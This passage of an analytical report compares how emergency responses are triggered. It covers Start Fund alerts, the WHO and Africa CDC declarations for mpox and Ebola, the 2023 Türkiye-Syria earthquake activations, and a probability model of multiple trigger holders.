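In March 2022, El Salvador's government declared its highest alert for wildfires, and the local charity PRO-VIDA raised an alert with the fund. PRO-VIDA and four international charities received £250,000 for firefighting kits, first-aid training and cash for households at risk. When the government issued another warning the following February, PRO-VIDA raised a second alert. This time the group received £300,000 and had 60 days to spend it instead of 45.

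Such an alert needs a credible forecast, and a general outlook for the season is not enough. FOREWARN, a specialist group of members and scientists, helps the committee assess the evidence. The timetable can also change, with members moving faster for an approaching cyclone or taking up to seven days over a slower threat.

Some of these activations will be for disasters that never happen. The handbook tells decision-makers to follow a "no-regrets approach" and to take risks, which suggests that the network would judge them by what they knew at the time. There is little evidence that the spending prevented harm. The El Salvador figures show how many people the projects reached, but not how many fires they prevented.

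The network also looks for threats itself. In the April issue of its *Start Fund Monthly Risk Bulletin* (2026), Start Network listed flooding in East Africa and a cyclone in the Pacific among its main concerns and invited members to raise alerts. Since June 2026, members have been able to apply for up to £5,000 to write a plan that sets the forecast level that should prompt an alert. Even when a forecast reaches that level, the committee still has to approve funding for the alert.

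### Speed, judgment and conflicts of interest

The fund took 68 hours on average to disburse money, which is within its target. Projects took an average of 12.9 days after selection to reach people affected by the crisis, although the handbook requires them to do so within seven days of their start date. The two periods may not begin on the same day, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. Help therefore typically arrives about two weeks after the alert. Most of the delay occurs after the funding decision, so deciding faster would save only hours.

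Evidence on the quality of the decisions is patchier. Start Network's *The Start Fund*, an evaluation that the fund commissioned in late 2020, reported that earlier independent evaluations had judged the fund successful and unique. Start Network's *Start Fund Learning from Decision Making*, a 2018 review, examined the minutes of 64 allocation meetings and 42 project selection meetings for the reasons people gave. Minutes record stated reasons well but are unlikely to reveal favouritism, since anyone who backed a proposal because its author had backed theirs would probably not have said so.

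Start Network's *External Evaluation of the Start Fund Preparedness to Scale-Up*, from around the time the network became independent, examined whether the fund could grow beyond its income of £12 million to £13 million a year. The evaluators found agreement that it could reach £20 million without much change to its procedures, but they wanted more automation and found that members took part unevenly in decisions. Uneven participation matters because members review each other's alerts, and when any member can raise one, a few conscientious people can end up judging many. Under the 2023 handbook, members that don't take part can face sanctions, including expulsion.

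The same evaluation raised the question of who controls activation. The fund's long-term aim is to pass decisions to regional and national groups, but Start Network, in a post about the evaluation, called its system for activating alerts "relatively centralised". Project selection is much more local. Under the current rules, people on a rota drawn from the whole network still decide whether to spend, and people near the crisis decide which projects to fund.

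Conflicts of interest are most likely in the first decision, which is whether to release money. The handbook excludes applicants from project selection but states no similar exclusion for the allocation meeting, which takes place before anyone has applied. A committee member could vote to release money knowing that their own organisation would ask for some of it. The handbook does require decision-makers to set aside their employers' interests, and the committee's terms of reference may also deal with this. Barring every organisation that might apply would be awkward, because those working in the country usually know most about the crisis.

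Excluding applicants from project selection has a drawback too. In a country with few members, the organisations best able to judge the proposals may all want to submit one. The rules then allow selectors from elsewhere in the region, who will be more independent but may know less. The exclusion also can't stop members trading favours over time, since the person judging a proposal this month may need the applicant's vote next month. Sharing the minutes and an audio recording of each selection meeting with the whole network probably does more to prevent that.

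### The strain on the pot

The fund disbursed more than £20 million in 2022, about £21 million in 2023 and more than £20 million in 2024, while alerts became more frequent. If all 126 alerts of 2024 received money, the average was around £160,000, well below the average of about £230,000 per activation over the fund's first ten years. The trustees' report doesn't make clear whether the 126 include refusals, as the 804 do. If they do, the average award may not have fallen.

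The trustees wanted the fund to grow by at least 10% in 2025, while also warning of falling humanitarian aid. In March 2026 the IKEA Foundation gave €5.52 million to help the fund meet a surge in alerts from the Middle East and elsewhere, according to the foundation's page *Emergency Response to Global Humanitarian Crises* (2026). That is about a quarter of what the fund spends in a normal year. Alerts may therefore help raise money, but a fund that needs a special grant to meet a surge can't promise every good alert the same treatment.

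### Do refusals put members off?

Members that fail to get money may stop raising alerts, which would gradually make the alert system less open in practice than its rules suggest. More than 200 alerts were unsuccessful in ten years, so this could have happened many times.

The rise in alerts is somewhat reassuring, but it could have come entirely from new members while some older ones stopped raising alerts. The network received about 75 alerts a year between its launch and the end of 2022, just over 100 a year from early 2023 to April 2024, and at least 126 in 2024. Membership also grew, from nearly 100 in 2023 to 134 in 2024, and members raised roughly one alert each in both years. PRO-VIDA's return in 2023 doesn't show whether members come back after an unsuccessful alert, because its first alert had succeeded.

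A refusal should do a member little harm. The alert note is short, the handbook sets no penalty for an unsuccessful alert, and the member has not yet written a proposal. A small local charity may still hesitate to ask more than a hundred organisations to interrupt their work for a crisis that the committee might dismiss, particularly if the charity has had an alert refused before. A large international charity whose staff know the procedure would probably hesitate less.

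To test this properly, a researcher would compare how often organisations raised alerts after a refusal and after a success, adjusting for the number of crises where they worked. Start Network publishes decisions on individual alerts on its website, which may provide much of the necessary data.

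## WHO and Africa CDC declaring the mpox emergency

A Start Fund member loses little if its alert fails, but a government that reports a dangerous outbreak may lose flights, tourists and export orders within days, even if the outbreak turns out to be small. The global health emergency system depends on governments reporting anyway. One official, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), then decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency. Since 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, has also declared emergencies that apply only to Africa. Both bodies declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash and sometimes kills, and they ended their declarations months apart.

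### The duty to report

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Under the text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), each state must have an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Officials assess a suspicious event by asking whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it might lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. States must always notify WHO of a few diseases, such as smallpox.

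The 24-hour reporting deadline starts once the state has made its own assessment, so a government that is slow to assess an outbreak can report late without breaking the rule. UN leaders can be late in much the same way under the 48-hour deadline for a scale-up.

If a government keeps quiet about an outbreak, WHO can follow up reports from other sources, such as doctors or journalists, and the government must reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states. States should also tell WHO about infected travellers or contaminated goods that point to an outbreak elsewhere. Many bodies can therefore alert WHO to an outbreak, but their reports alone cannot start an international emergency.

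### The Director-General's decision

A public health emergency of international concern is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. This definition sets a fairly high threshold for seriousness but requires little proof, because a potential need for coordination is enough.

The Director-General first consults the affected state. If the two agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency. The Director-General picks the committee's members from a standing roster, and they should include an expert nominated by the affected state. That state can argue its case to the committee, but it can't postpone the meeting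 or veto the outcome. The committee only advises, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

A declaration places few obligations on other governments. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which are non-binding and lapse after three months unless renewed. The emergency has no expiry date, and WHO was still extending its 2014 polio emergency more than eleven years later. An emergency ends when the Director-General, after consulting the affected states and the committee, judges that it no longer meets the definition.

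Like the Charter, WHO's system asks little of its members, but unlike the Charter, only one official, the Director-General, can declare an emergency. This is probably because a declaration can seriously harm the country it names, as other governments often respond with restrictions that WHO has advised against.

### A new tier at the top

Amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 created a higher category, the pandemic emergency. It applies when a communicable disease has spread widely to and within several countries, is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, is causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requires rapid action across whole governments and societies. For the first three conditions, a high risk is enough. The Director-General decides whether to declare a pandemic emergency in the same way as an ordinary one. The new category adds few duties of its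 own, since the amended rules on money and access to medicines mostly apply to both.

The negotiators also considered a lower tier, an "early action alert" for events that fell short of an international emergency, but states rejected it. Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer* reports that a review committee had earlier doubted the value of an intermediate level because it would not make countries act on WHO's advice.

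The United States and a few other countries formally rejected the amendments and are not bound by them. They rejected them mainly to assert sovereignty over health security, according to South Centre (2025), a research body of developing countries that considers the rejections misguided.

### Two late declarations for Ebola

WHO publicly reported Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014, and the virus had reached Liberia by the end of the month. Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, declared an emergency on 8 August, when the disease had killed nearly 1,000 people. She did not convene the Emergency Committee until that week, so the committee did not cause the delay. The Associated Press later published internal emails from June 2014 in which senior WHO staff worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000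 people.

The government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo announced an Ebola outbreak in the east of the country on 1 August 2018. The committee advised against declaring an emergency in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan, accepted its advice each time. By the June meeting the disease had spread to Uganda, but members thought that a declaration would bring little benefit and might provoke harmful restrictions on travel and trade.

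The definition of an emergency does not include whether declaring one would help. The members were in effect adding that test, which was sensible if they were right about the restrictions. But it also made fear of other governments' reactions a reason for WHO not to describe the outbreak accurately. The committee changed its advice on 17 July 2019, three days after health officials announced a case in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. By then almost 1,700 people had died, and the UN had begun its scale-up for the outbreak a month earlier.

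The 2014 delay in West Africa probably did more harm than the delay in Congo, where international teams were already at work and had a vaccine that responders lacked in 2014. Both still count as missed emergencies, because WHO eventually accepted that each outbreak qualified, and the main conditions had been present for weeks or months by then.

### Mpox in 2022

In May 2022 mpox began to spread in many countries that had seldom or never seen it. WHO's emergency committee met on 23 June and advised against declaring an emergency, and Tedros agreed, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). He asked it to reconsider a month later. The members met for seven hours on 21 July but did not reach a consensus (WHO, 2022).

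Tedros declared the emergency anyway on 23 July, when 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases. Science's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* quotes him as saying that nine committee members were against and six in favour. No Director-General had previously declared an emergency without the committee's support. The outbreak had killed only five people, and some opponents feared that a declaration would stigmatise gay and bisexual men, who accounted for most of the cases. Lawrence Gostin, a global health policy specialist at Georgetown University, told Science that the opposition was "baffling" because the outbreak clearly met the criteria.

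One person with the power to declare an emergency can act even when advisers are divided, whereas a committee that needs consensus can be unable to decide. But Tedros had waited a month after the first refusal to declare an emergency, so his final decision was less bold than it looked. An expert who welcomed the declaration said it would also have been right a month earlier.

### Africa CDC's declaration of 2024

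WHO ended the 2022 emergency on 11 May 2023, as cases fell in Europe and the Americas. Later that year a new strain began to spread in eastern Congo, and by July 2024 it had reached four neighbouring countries that had not reported mpox before.

A 2022 revision of its statute gave Africa CDC the power to declare a public health emergency of continental security. Its Director General, Jean Kaseya, makes the declaration after taking advice from a group of experts. In 2026 he also consulted the heads of the African Union Commission and WHO, citing the statute's article on declarations (Africa CDC's *Ebola Response* (2026)). Africa CDC therefore also leaves the declaration to one person, who does not need WHO's agreement.

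Kaseya first used the power on 13 August 2024. By then at least 12 African countries had reported mpox outbreaks, with 2,863 confirmed cases, more than 17,000 suspected cases and 517 deaths, according to Olaoluwa and Biose (2026), writing for Nigeria Health Watch. Africa CDC later attributed the decision to 80,276 suspected cases and 1,340 deaths in 2024, but these look like totals for the whole year, most of which nobody could have known about in August.

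WHO's committee met the next day, and Tedros declared a global emergency within hours. He had announced a week earlier that he would convene the committee, so Africa CDC probably did not force the decision, though it may have added some pressure.

| Declarer | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, first mpox emergency | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | About 9½ months |
| Africa CDC | 13 August 2024 | 22 January 2026 | About 17 months |
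| WHO, second mpox emergency | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | Nearly 13 months |

### Why the emergencies ended at different times

WHO and Africa CDC declared their mpox emergencies a day apart but ended them 139 days apart. When WHO ended its emergency in September 2025, both were looking at much the same outbreak. According to CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency*, Tedros said he did so because scientists better understood transmission and the risks of severe illness, and because the worst-affected countries had built up their ability to respond.

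Africa CDC's advisers had met three days earlier and unanimously recommended continuing the emergency. They acknowledged that weekly confirmed cases had fallen by 52% between late spring and midsummer. But cases were surging in Ghana, Liberia, Kenya, Zambia and Tanzania, and the virus had newly appeared in six other countries. They also warned that ending the emergency too soon could reduce funding and make governments complacent (Africa CDC (2025)).

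WHO and Africa CDC disagreed partly about what an emergency declaration is for. Under WHO's rules, an emergency ends when the event no longer meets the definition, while Africa CDC's advisers openly considered what they would lose by ending it. UN officials faced the same temptation to prolong scale-ups for their benefits. Africa CDC's advisers seem to have recognised the problem, since they proposed graded alerts so that countries could stay watchful without a permanent emergency.

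Kaseya ended the continental emergency on 22 January 2026, again on his advisers' recommendation. Suspected cases had fallen by 40% and confirmed cases by 60% between early and late 2025, according to Africa CDC's *Lifting of Mpox As a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security (Phecs)* (2026). WHO and Africa CDC may both have been right to end their emergencies when they did. WHO had to judge whether mpox still needed exceptional global coordination, and a disease can stop being a global emergency while several African countries are still struggling with it.

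### Ebola in 2026

On 15 May 2026 Congo and Uganda announced outbreaks of Ebola caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus. Tedros declared an international emergency two days later. According to WHO (2026), he was the first Director-General to do so before convening an Emergency Committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency, which was an early test of that new tier.

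Tedros relied on an article that lets the Director-General ask the committee for recommendations only, and not whether there is an emergency, if the affected states agree that there is one. The same article lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider, so a stricter reader could object to his approach. He had consulted both health ministers, who cooperated. If either government had disagreed, the rules would have required him to ask the committee whether there was an emergency.

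The evidence was thin, with eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Congo's Ituri province, and two confirmed cases among travellers in Uganda. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). Africa CDC declared its own emergency on 18 May, this time a day after WHO.

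| Outbreak | First public report | WHO emergency | Days between | Reported toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | More than 28,600 cases, over 11,000 deaths |
| DR Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | 3,481 cases, 2,299 deaths |
| DR Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | 11,613 confirmed cases, 5,678 deaths in DR Congo by 17 November 2026 |

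The totals for the two earlier epidemics come from Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*, and the 2026 totals come from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

Despite the quickest declaration of the three, the epidemic has grown about twice as fast as West Africa's did in its first six months. Uganda found no new cases between 16 July and late August, but Congo is still reporting 400 to 500 new infections a week. The virus had circulated unnoticed before May, and doctors had no approved vaccine or treatment for it. Armed groups have attacked health teams, and some health workers have gone unpaid since August. Nobody knows how much worse the epidemic would have been if Tedros had waited, but a prompt declaration could not make up for these problems. He kept the emergency in force on 18 November.

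### What the declarations changed

Africa CDC credits the mpox response with raising more than $1 billion, deploying over five million vaccine doses in 16 countries and increasing laboratory capacity more than tenfold. Africa CDC and WHO ran the response jointly, so neither can credit these results to its own declaration. The vaccine figure is also far higher than the one Africa CDC reported in September 2025, when just over one million doses had reached 921,000 people in 12 countries. Either vaccination sped up greatly over the next few months or the later total includes doses that countries had received but not yet used.

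The 2022 emergency did much less for Africa. By Africa CDC's account, African countries had little access in those years to vaccines and treatments that were available elsewhere. After the 2024 declarations, the first large shipment reached Congo within about three weeks, and vaccination began in October. But WHO had asked vaccine manufacturers to apply for emergency approval a few days before either body declared an emergency. The declarations probably sped up deliveries without being the only reason for them.

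A declaration can also trigger commitments by other organisations. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) promotes a target of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days. It began counting on the day of WHO's 2026 declaration (IPPS, *Day Zero*, 2026), and the 100 days ended on 25 August. The immediate funding was small. By 20 May, WHO had committed $3.9 million from its emergency fund, including some it had approved earlier, and Africa CDC had added $2 million from its own funds.

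Research on whether declarations speed up the response is limited. *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg, 2018) compared the outbreaks of swine flu in 2009, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016, and concluded that slow international mobilisation caused more delay than weak surveillance. This supports earlier declarations if governments act on them, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of a declaration from that of the alarming news that prompted it.

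Covid-19 gives reason to doubt that governments act on emergency declarations. WHO declared an emergency 27 days before Italy requested masks, yet Italy's neighbours had not built up stocks. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic blamed both the response and the International Health Regulations, which it said served "to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action" (quoted in Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB*).

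### The price of reporting

WHO's 2026 declaration advised every country not to close borders or restrict travel and trade, because this pushes people towards unmonitored crossings. The United States soon barred most foreigners who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan. Africa CDC's *Statement on United States (US) Travel Restrictions* (2026) accepted that governments have a right to protect their people but argued that broad restrictions "discourage transparency".

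The regulations allow governments to take stricter measures than WHO recommends if those measures are based on scientific evidence and restrict traffic no more than necessary. A government that refuses entry to travellers must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask it to reconsider, but there is no penalty if it declines.

The affected country bears most of the economic cost of reporting an outbreak. South Africa's scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and dozens of governments suspended flights from southern Africa within days. A health minister elsewhere could reasonably conclude that waiting for more evidence was safer. It is hard to know how often governments delay reports for this reason, because an outbreak that a government hides leaves no record. Congo and Uganda reported promptly in 2026, and WHO publicly thanked them for their frankness,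 but praise does little to make up for lost trade.

The same fear of bans can influence the body that declares an emergency, as it did in 2014 and 2019. Letting more bodies declare emergencies would not remove this fear, because governments would still respond with bans. A fund that compensated countries for reporting early might help more, but it would need rules to prevent governments from exaggerating outbreaks.

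### One global voice or regional ones

The main argument for leaving declarations to WHO is clarity. Airlines, vaccine makers and finance ministries all need to know whether there is an emergency, and conflicting answers from several bodies could make each easier to ignore. In early September 2025, Africa CDC said mpox was still a continental emergency, and a day later WHO said it was no longer an international one. WHO also has near-universal membership and legal powers to demand information from governments. Africa CDC depends on its member states' cooperation and has no comparable reach outside the continent.

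The main argument for letting regional bodies declare emergencies is that risk varies by region. In May 2026 WHO rated the risk from Ebola as high in Congo and the region but low globally. A regional official has less reason than a global one to hesitate over such an outbreak. In allAfrica's *L'Africa CDC plaide pour une prise en main de la sécurité sanitaire* (2026), Kaseya argues more broadly for African control, calling for Africans to lead emergency responses and for African governments to provide more of the money.

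A regional body that can declare emergencies also provides some protection against another delay like the one in 2014, but Africa CDC has not yet had to declare one while WHO refused. In both of its emergencies so far, the two bodies declared within a day of each other. Kaseya consulted Tedros before the second, and many of the same governments and experts advise both bodies, so they may well make the same mistakes. They are most independent at the end of an emergency, when each follows its own advisers and Africa CDC has more to lose from ending it too early.

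Having both WHO and Africa CDC declare emergencies has caused few problems so far, because they share the work that follows. For mpox and again for Ebola, they set up a joint management team with one plan and one budget. When WHO ended its mpox emergency in 2025, the joint team could carry on under Africa CDC's continental declaration.

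## Many triggers and one declarer compared

WHO and Africa CDC can be compared directly on mpox because both were monitoring the same disease. The other systems are seldom used in the same disaster. One exception was the response to the two earthquakes that struck southern Türkiye and northern Syria on 6 February 2023 and killed more than 50,000 people. Within eight days, different people had activated the Charter, the EU mechanism and the UN scale-up.

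### The earthquakes of February 2023

The first earthquake, of magnitude 7.8, struck at 04:17 Turkish time and the second at 13:24, according to UNITAR's *UNOSAT Emergency Mapping Service Activated over Syria and Türkiye Following Major Earthquakes* (2023). The table gives the main requests and decisions, also in Turkish time.

| When | Who acted | For | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Feb, within two hours of the first earthquake | Turkish government asks for international help | Türkiye | 225 search teams with 11,320 people |
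| 6 Feb, 07:04 or 08:25 | Turkish disaster authority (AFAD) activates the Charter | Türkiye | 48 maps and other products |
| 6 Feb, 11:29 or 14:23 | UNOSAT activates the Charter for the Red Cross federation | Syria | Satellite images and maps |
| 6 Feb | Turkish government activates the EU mechanism | Türkiye | Teams from ten countries that day, 39 offered in all |
| 7 Feb | Start Network members coordinate their support | Both countries | Unclear whether anyone raised a Start Fund alert |
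| 8 Feb, morning | Syrian government activates the EU mechanism | Syria | Offers of tents, beds, food and winter clothing |
| 9 Feb | World Food Programme makes its own request to the EU mechanism | Syria | Another route for EU aid |
| 14 Feb | Emergency Relief Coordinator declares a scale-up | Both countries | Extra staff and coordination until 17 May in Türkiye and 1 August in Syria |

The times of the two Charter requests are uncertain. The Conversation's *Earthquake in Turkey and Syria* (2023) puts them at 07:04 for Türkiye and 11:29 for Syria. The Charter's *Kahramanmaras earthquakes in Türkiye* (2023) gives 08:25 for the Turkish request, which may be when the Charter accepted it. For Syria, the Charter's *Earthquake in Syrian Arab Republic* (2023) gives the equivalent of 14:23 Turkish time, but a Russian-language copy of the same page gives 11:29. Even by the later times, both requests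 came within about ten hours of the first earthquake.

Türkiye's disaster authority made the Turkish request. For Syria, UNOSAT activated the Charter at the request of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. That request didn't depend on the Syrian government, which was then at war with the groups that held much of the north-west.

On the first day of the earthquake response, the EU's foreign policy chief and its crisis commissioner announced search teams for Türkiye (Borrell and Lenarčič, 2023). The European Commission (2023) later counted 1,750 rescue workers and 111 search dogs offered by 24 countries, and called it the mechanism's biggest search and rescue operation. Three years earlier, Italy had received nothing through the same mechanism. The countries that sent rescuers to Türkiye did not expect to need them at home that week.

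Syria's government asked the EU for search teams, shelter and medicine two days after the earthquake, according to EU Neighbours South's *Earthquake* (2023). It had never asked the EU for help before, Strauss reported for Reuters in *Syria requests EU support for the first time after earthquake* (2023). The World Food Programme made a separate request the next day, according to EU Reporter. UN agencies can therefore also trigger EU help for a disaster outside the EU.

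The fullest account of the wider response, the Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation Steering Group's *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Earthquakes* (2025), describes a failure that none of these activations prevented. The Syrian government had not requested search teams for opposition-held areas in the north-west. OCHA's leaders asked 14 governments to send teams there anyway, but the governments declined, citing Syrian sovereignty. Some interviewees thought that governments also worried about their teams' safety and about helping a group on the UN's terrorism list.

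Local volunteers known as the White Helmets searched without thermal detectors or other specialist equipment, and could reach only about 5% of the affected areas. According to one account given to the evaluators, communities gave up on the fifth day, when people were probably still alive under the rubble. Rescuers in Türkiye pulled out three survivors 11 days after the earthquakes. The Emergency Relief Coordinator apologised publicly to the people of the north-west.

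The scale-up came eight days after the earthquakes, although the protocol's limit is 48 hours. The agencies' emergency directors had met on the first day, but they wanted to know what role the Turkish government saw for international agencies and whether aid workers could enter the north-west. Türkiye had its own strong disaster service and had asked the UN not to respond to earlier earthquakes, including one in Izmir in 2020, so the first question was reasonable.

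The Start Fund and WHO's emergency powers are harder to place in this timeline. Mutune (2023), in *Start Network's Statement on the Türkiye*, reported on 7 February that members were coordinating their support. But the fund exists for crises that larger donors overlook, and this one drew worldwide attention. WHO declares emergencies over health threats that could spread between countries, so an earthquake would not normally lead to a declaration.

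### What the eight days cost

In 2023 the Charter, which has many triggers, took hours, and the scale-up, which has a single declarer, took eight days. These times are hard to compare because the tasks were so different. The Charter used satellites already in orbit to photograph a place, while the scale-up was supposed to reorganise the work of about 20 large organisations in two countries.

The Charter needs few extra resources for each activation. According to *International Charter Newsletter Issue 26*, it supplied 10,645 images for 27 disasters, or about 394 each, while the South Korean agency led it. It received two or three calls a week in February and March 2023. By contrast, four other scale-ups were already competing for staff on 14 February, and IASC noted in 2024 that total funding doesn't grow in proportion to the number of scale-ups.

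The responses also differ in whose permission they need. Satellites don't need a border opened, but search teams need permission to enter, and relief convoys into north-west Syria needed a UN Security Council resolution as well as open roads. These differences in permission probably explain more of the difference in speed than the number of trigger holders does. In Türkiye, the government's request brought the first UN coordination team within 22 hours, without any declaration from UN headquarters.

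It is fairer to compare the scale-up with what the agencies did while they waited for it. Most started work at once, handing out stocks already in the country, moving staff in and using existing contracts with local charities. Some declared internal emergencies within hours, others took until early March, and one UN agency never did. The evaluators found that the scale of the disaster was so obvious that nobody needed a declaration to see it. The delayed scale-up therefore seems to have done little harm in Türkiye.

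An earlier declaration would not have brought search teams to north-west Syria either, since the UN has none and relies on governments to send them. The Coordinator used part of the eight days to secure two more border crossings and entry for international staff, who had been unable to work in the area for years. But a Coordinator could presumably declare first and negotiate such access afterwards.

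These findings come from an evaluation based on 174 interviews, consultations with 222 affected people and a survey of 136 aid workers. An independent consultancy carried it out, but UN agencies paid for it and helped to manage it. Its most serious criticism is of governments, which suits the agencies. But the absence of the search teams isn't in dispute, and the people who described digging for relatives with shovels had no reason to protect the UN.

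### The five systems side by side

The next table sets out the five systems by the five parts of an activation, with the main failure in each one's record.

| | Charter | UN scale-up | EU mechanism | Start Fund | WHO and Africa CDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger holder | More than 100 registered users, plus UN and Asian intermediaries | Emergency Relief Coordinator alone | Any affected country, the UN and some other international bodies | Any of 134 members raises an alert, and a few peers activate | The head of each body |
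| Threshold | Major, sudden disaster, within ten days | Exceptional crisis, on about a day's evidence | Any disaster with an actual or possible severe impact | Small or medium crisis that others overlook | For WHO, an extraordinary event that could spread abroad |
| Screening | Caller's identity and a complete form | Advice from agency directors and heads | Very little | Survey of members, then a committee vote | Consultation with states and usually an expert committee |
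| What it commits others to | Best efforts with existing satellites | Senior staff, coordinators and funds, with deadlines | A prompt answer, which can be no, except for rescEU | Money already in the pot, usually up to £1 million | Non-binding advice |
| Deactivation | Project manager closes it, usually within a month | Expires after six months, or nine if extended | Request lapses after 90 days unless justified again | Projects end after 45 or 60 days | The head of the body ends it |
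| Main failure | No request for many deadly disasters | Late declarations and long overruns | No masks for Italy in 2020 | Help arrives about two weeks after an alert | Ebola declarations months late in 2014 and 2019 |

The bottom row contains no false alarms. Systems with many trigger holders failed because nobody called or because the call brought too little. The two with single declarers failed mostly by acting late. The absence of false alarms may partly reflect what gets recorded, since missed emergencies leave deaths that can be counted, while an unnecessary activation usually leaves only some wasted work. Still, none of the five systems has a record of the damaging false alarms that people tend to fear from an easy trigger. Either the screening is good enough, or false alarms do too little harm for anyone to complain about.

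### How the number of triggers changes the odds

A simple calculation shows how much the number of trigger holders could matter. Suppose each of n holders raises the alarm over a given event with probability p, without knowing what the others are doing, and the response starts when at least k of them raise the alarm.

The chance that one particular set of j holders raises the alarm and the rest stay silent is pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. Many different sets of j holders are possible, and their number, written C(n, j), is n! / (j! × (n − j)!). Multiplying the two gives the binomial formula for the chance that exactly j holders raise the alarm:

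C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

The response starts if at least k of the n parties raise the alarm. The chance of activation is therefore 1 minus the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of the binomial probability that exactly j parties raise it. If a single alarm is enough, the response fails to start only when nobody raises one, so the chance of activation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 20 trigger holders decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of raising the alarm over a harmless event and a 30% chance of raising it over a real emergency. The chance that all 20 stay silent about a harmless event is 0.95²⁰, or 35.8%, so a rule that needs only one alarm gives a false alarm 64% of the time. Exactly one holder raises the alarm in 37.7% of cases and exactly two in 18.9%. Fewer than three therefore do so in 92.5% of cases, and a rule that needs three gives a false alarm in the other 7.5%. The same calculation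 with 30% in place of 5% gives each rule's chance of detecting a real emergency.

The last two columns of the table apply these chances to 1,000 worrying events, of which 10 are real emergencies.

| Rule | False-alarm chance | Detection chance | False alarms among 990 harmless events | Emergencies caught out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single declarer with the same skill | 5% | 30% | 50 | 3.0 |
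| Any one of 20 | 64% | 99.9% | 635 | 10.0 |
| Any two of 20 | 26% | 99.2% | 262 | 9.9 |
| Any three of 20 | 7.5% | 96.5% | 75 | 9.6 |
| Any four of 20 | 1.6% | 89.3% | 16 | 8.9 |
| Any five of 20 | 0.3% | 76.2% | 3 | 7.6 |

On these assumptions, requiring any four of 20 holders to agree would catch nearly three times as many emergencies as a single declarer, with a third of the false alarms. Adding triggers is certain to increase false alarms only when one alarm is enough. Requiring a few holders to agree filters out most individual mistakes, because two or three people seldom make the same mistake independently.

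The best value of k depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a false alarm. Requiring one alarm instead of three would catch, on average, about a third of an additional emergency and cause 560 more false alarms. If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a rule of four is the best of the rules compared. At 300 times, a rule of three is best. Letting any one holder activate is best only when a missed emergency is more than about 5,500 times as bad. That figure depends heavily on how rare real emergencies are, and would be about 55 if half of the worrying events were real.

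The comparison is unfair to the single declarer in one respect, since a real one takes advice. A Coordinator who declared a scale-up whenever three of 20 agencies raised the alarm would get the same results as a three-of-20 rule. The advantage comes from having many people watching for trouble and acting on their reports. A declarer adds a step at which a report can stall. If the Coordinator hesitated too long in three such cases out of ten, detection would drop from 96.5% to about 68%. WHO's delay over Ebola in 2014 looks like an example of this hesitation.

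The calculation also makes large networks look better than they are, because n should include only holders who could notice the emergency. The Charter has more than 100 users, but a disaster agency in Chile is unlikely to request images of a flood in Kenya. For most disasters that number is probably two or three, such as the national agency, UNOSAT and Sentinel Asia. With three holders and an any-one rule, the chance of a false alarm is 14% and the chance of detection is 66%, which is still much better than one holder's chance of detection.

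### When trigger holders share their evidence

The figures for 20 holders assume that each decides independently. In practice, they may read the same bulletins, use the same sensors or consult the same laboratory.

Suppose that all 20 trigger holders depend on one monitoring service, which picks up 40% of real emergencies. When it does, each holder has a 75% chance of raising the alarm. Each therefore still has a 30% chance of detecting an emergency. But when the service misses an emergency, all 20 miss it, and when it picks one up, at least three will almost certainly react. Together they detect 40% of emergencies instead of 96.5%. That is only ten percentage points better than one holder, so the shared source has removed about 85% of the gain from having 20.

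False alarms become correlated as well. If the service wrongly signals an emergency in one in 15 harmless cases, each holder still has its usual 5% chance of a false alarm. Under an any-one rule, the network's chance is 6.7% instead of 64%, because the mistakes happen on the same occasions. With fully shared evidence, it hardly matters whether the rule requires one alarm or five. Adding trigger holders does little to change the rate of missed emergencies or false alarms, and the money would be better spent on a second monitoring service.

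Real networks fall somewhere in between. Relying on shared evidence looks harmless in earthquakes, because seismometers are reliable and a collapsed city is impossible to miss. Outbreaks are harder to detect. The 2026 Ebola epidemic spread unnoticed for some time before health officials announced it, and letting more bodies declare an emergency would not have helped while none of them knew about it.

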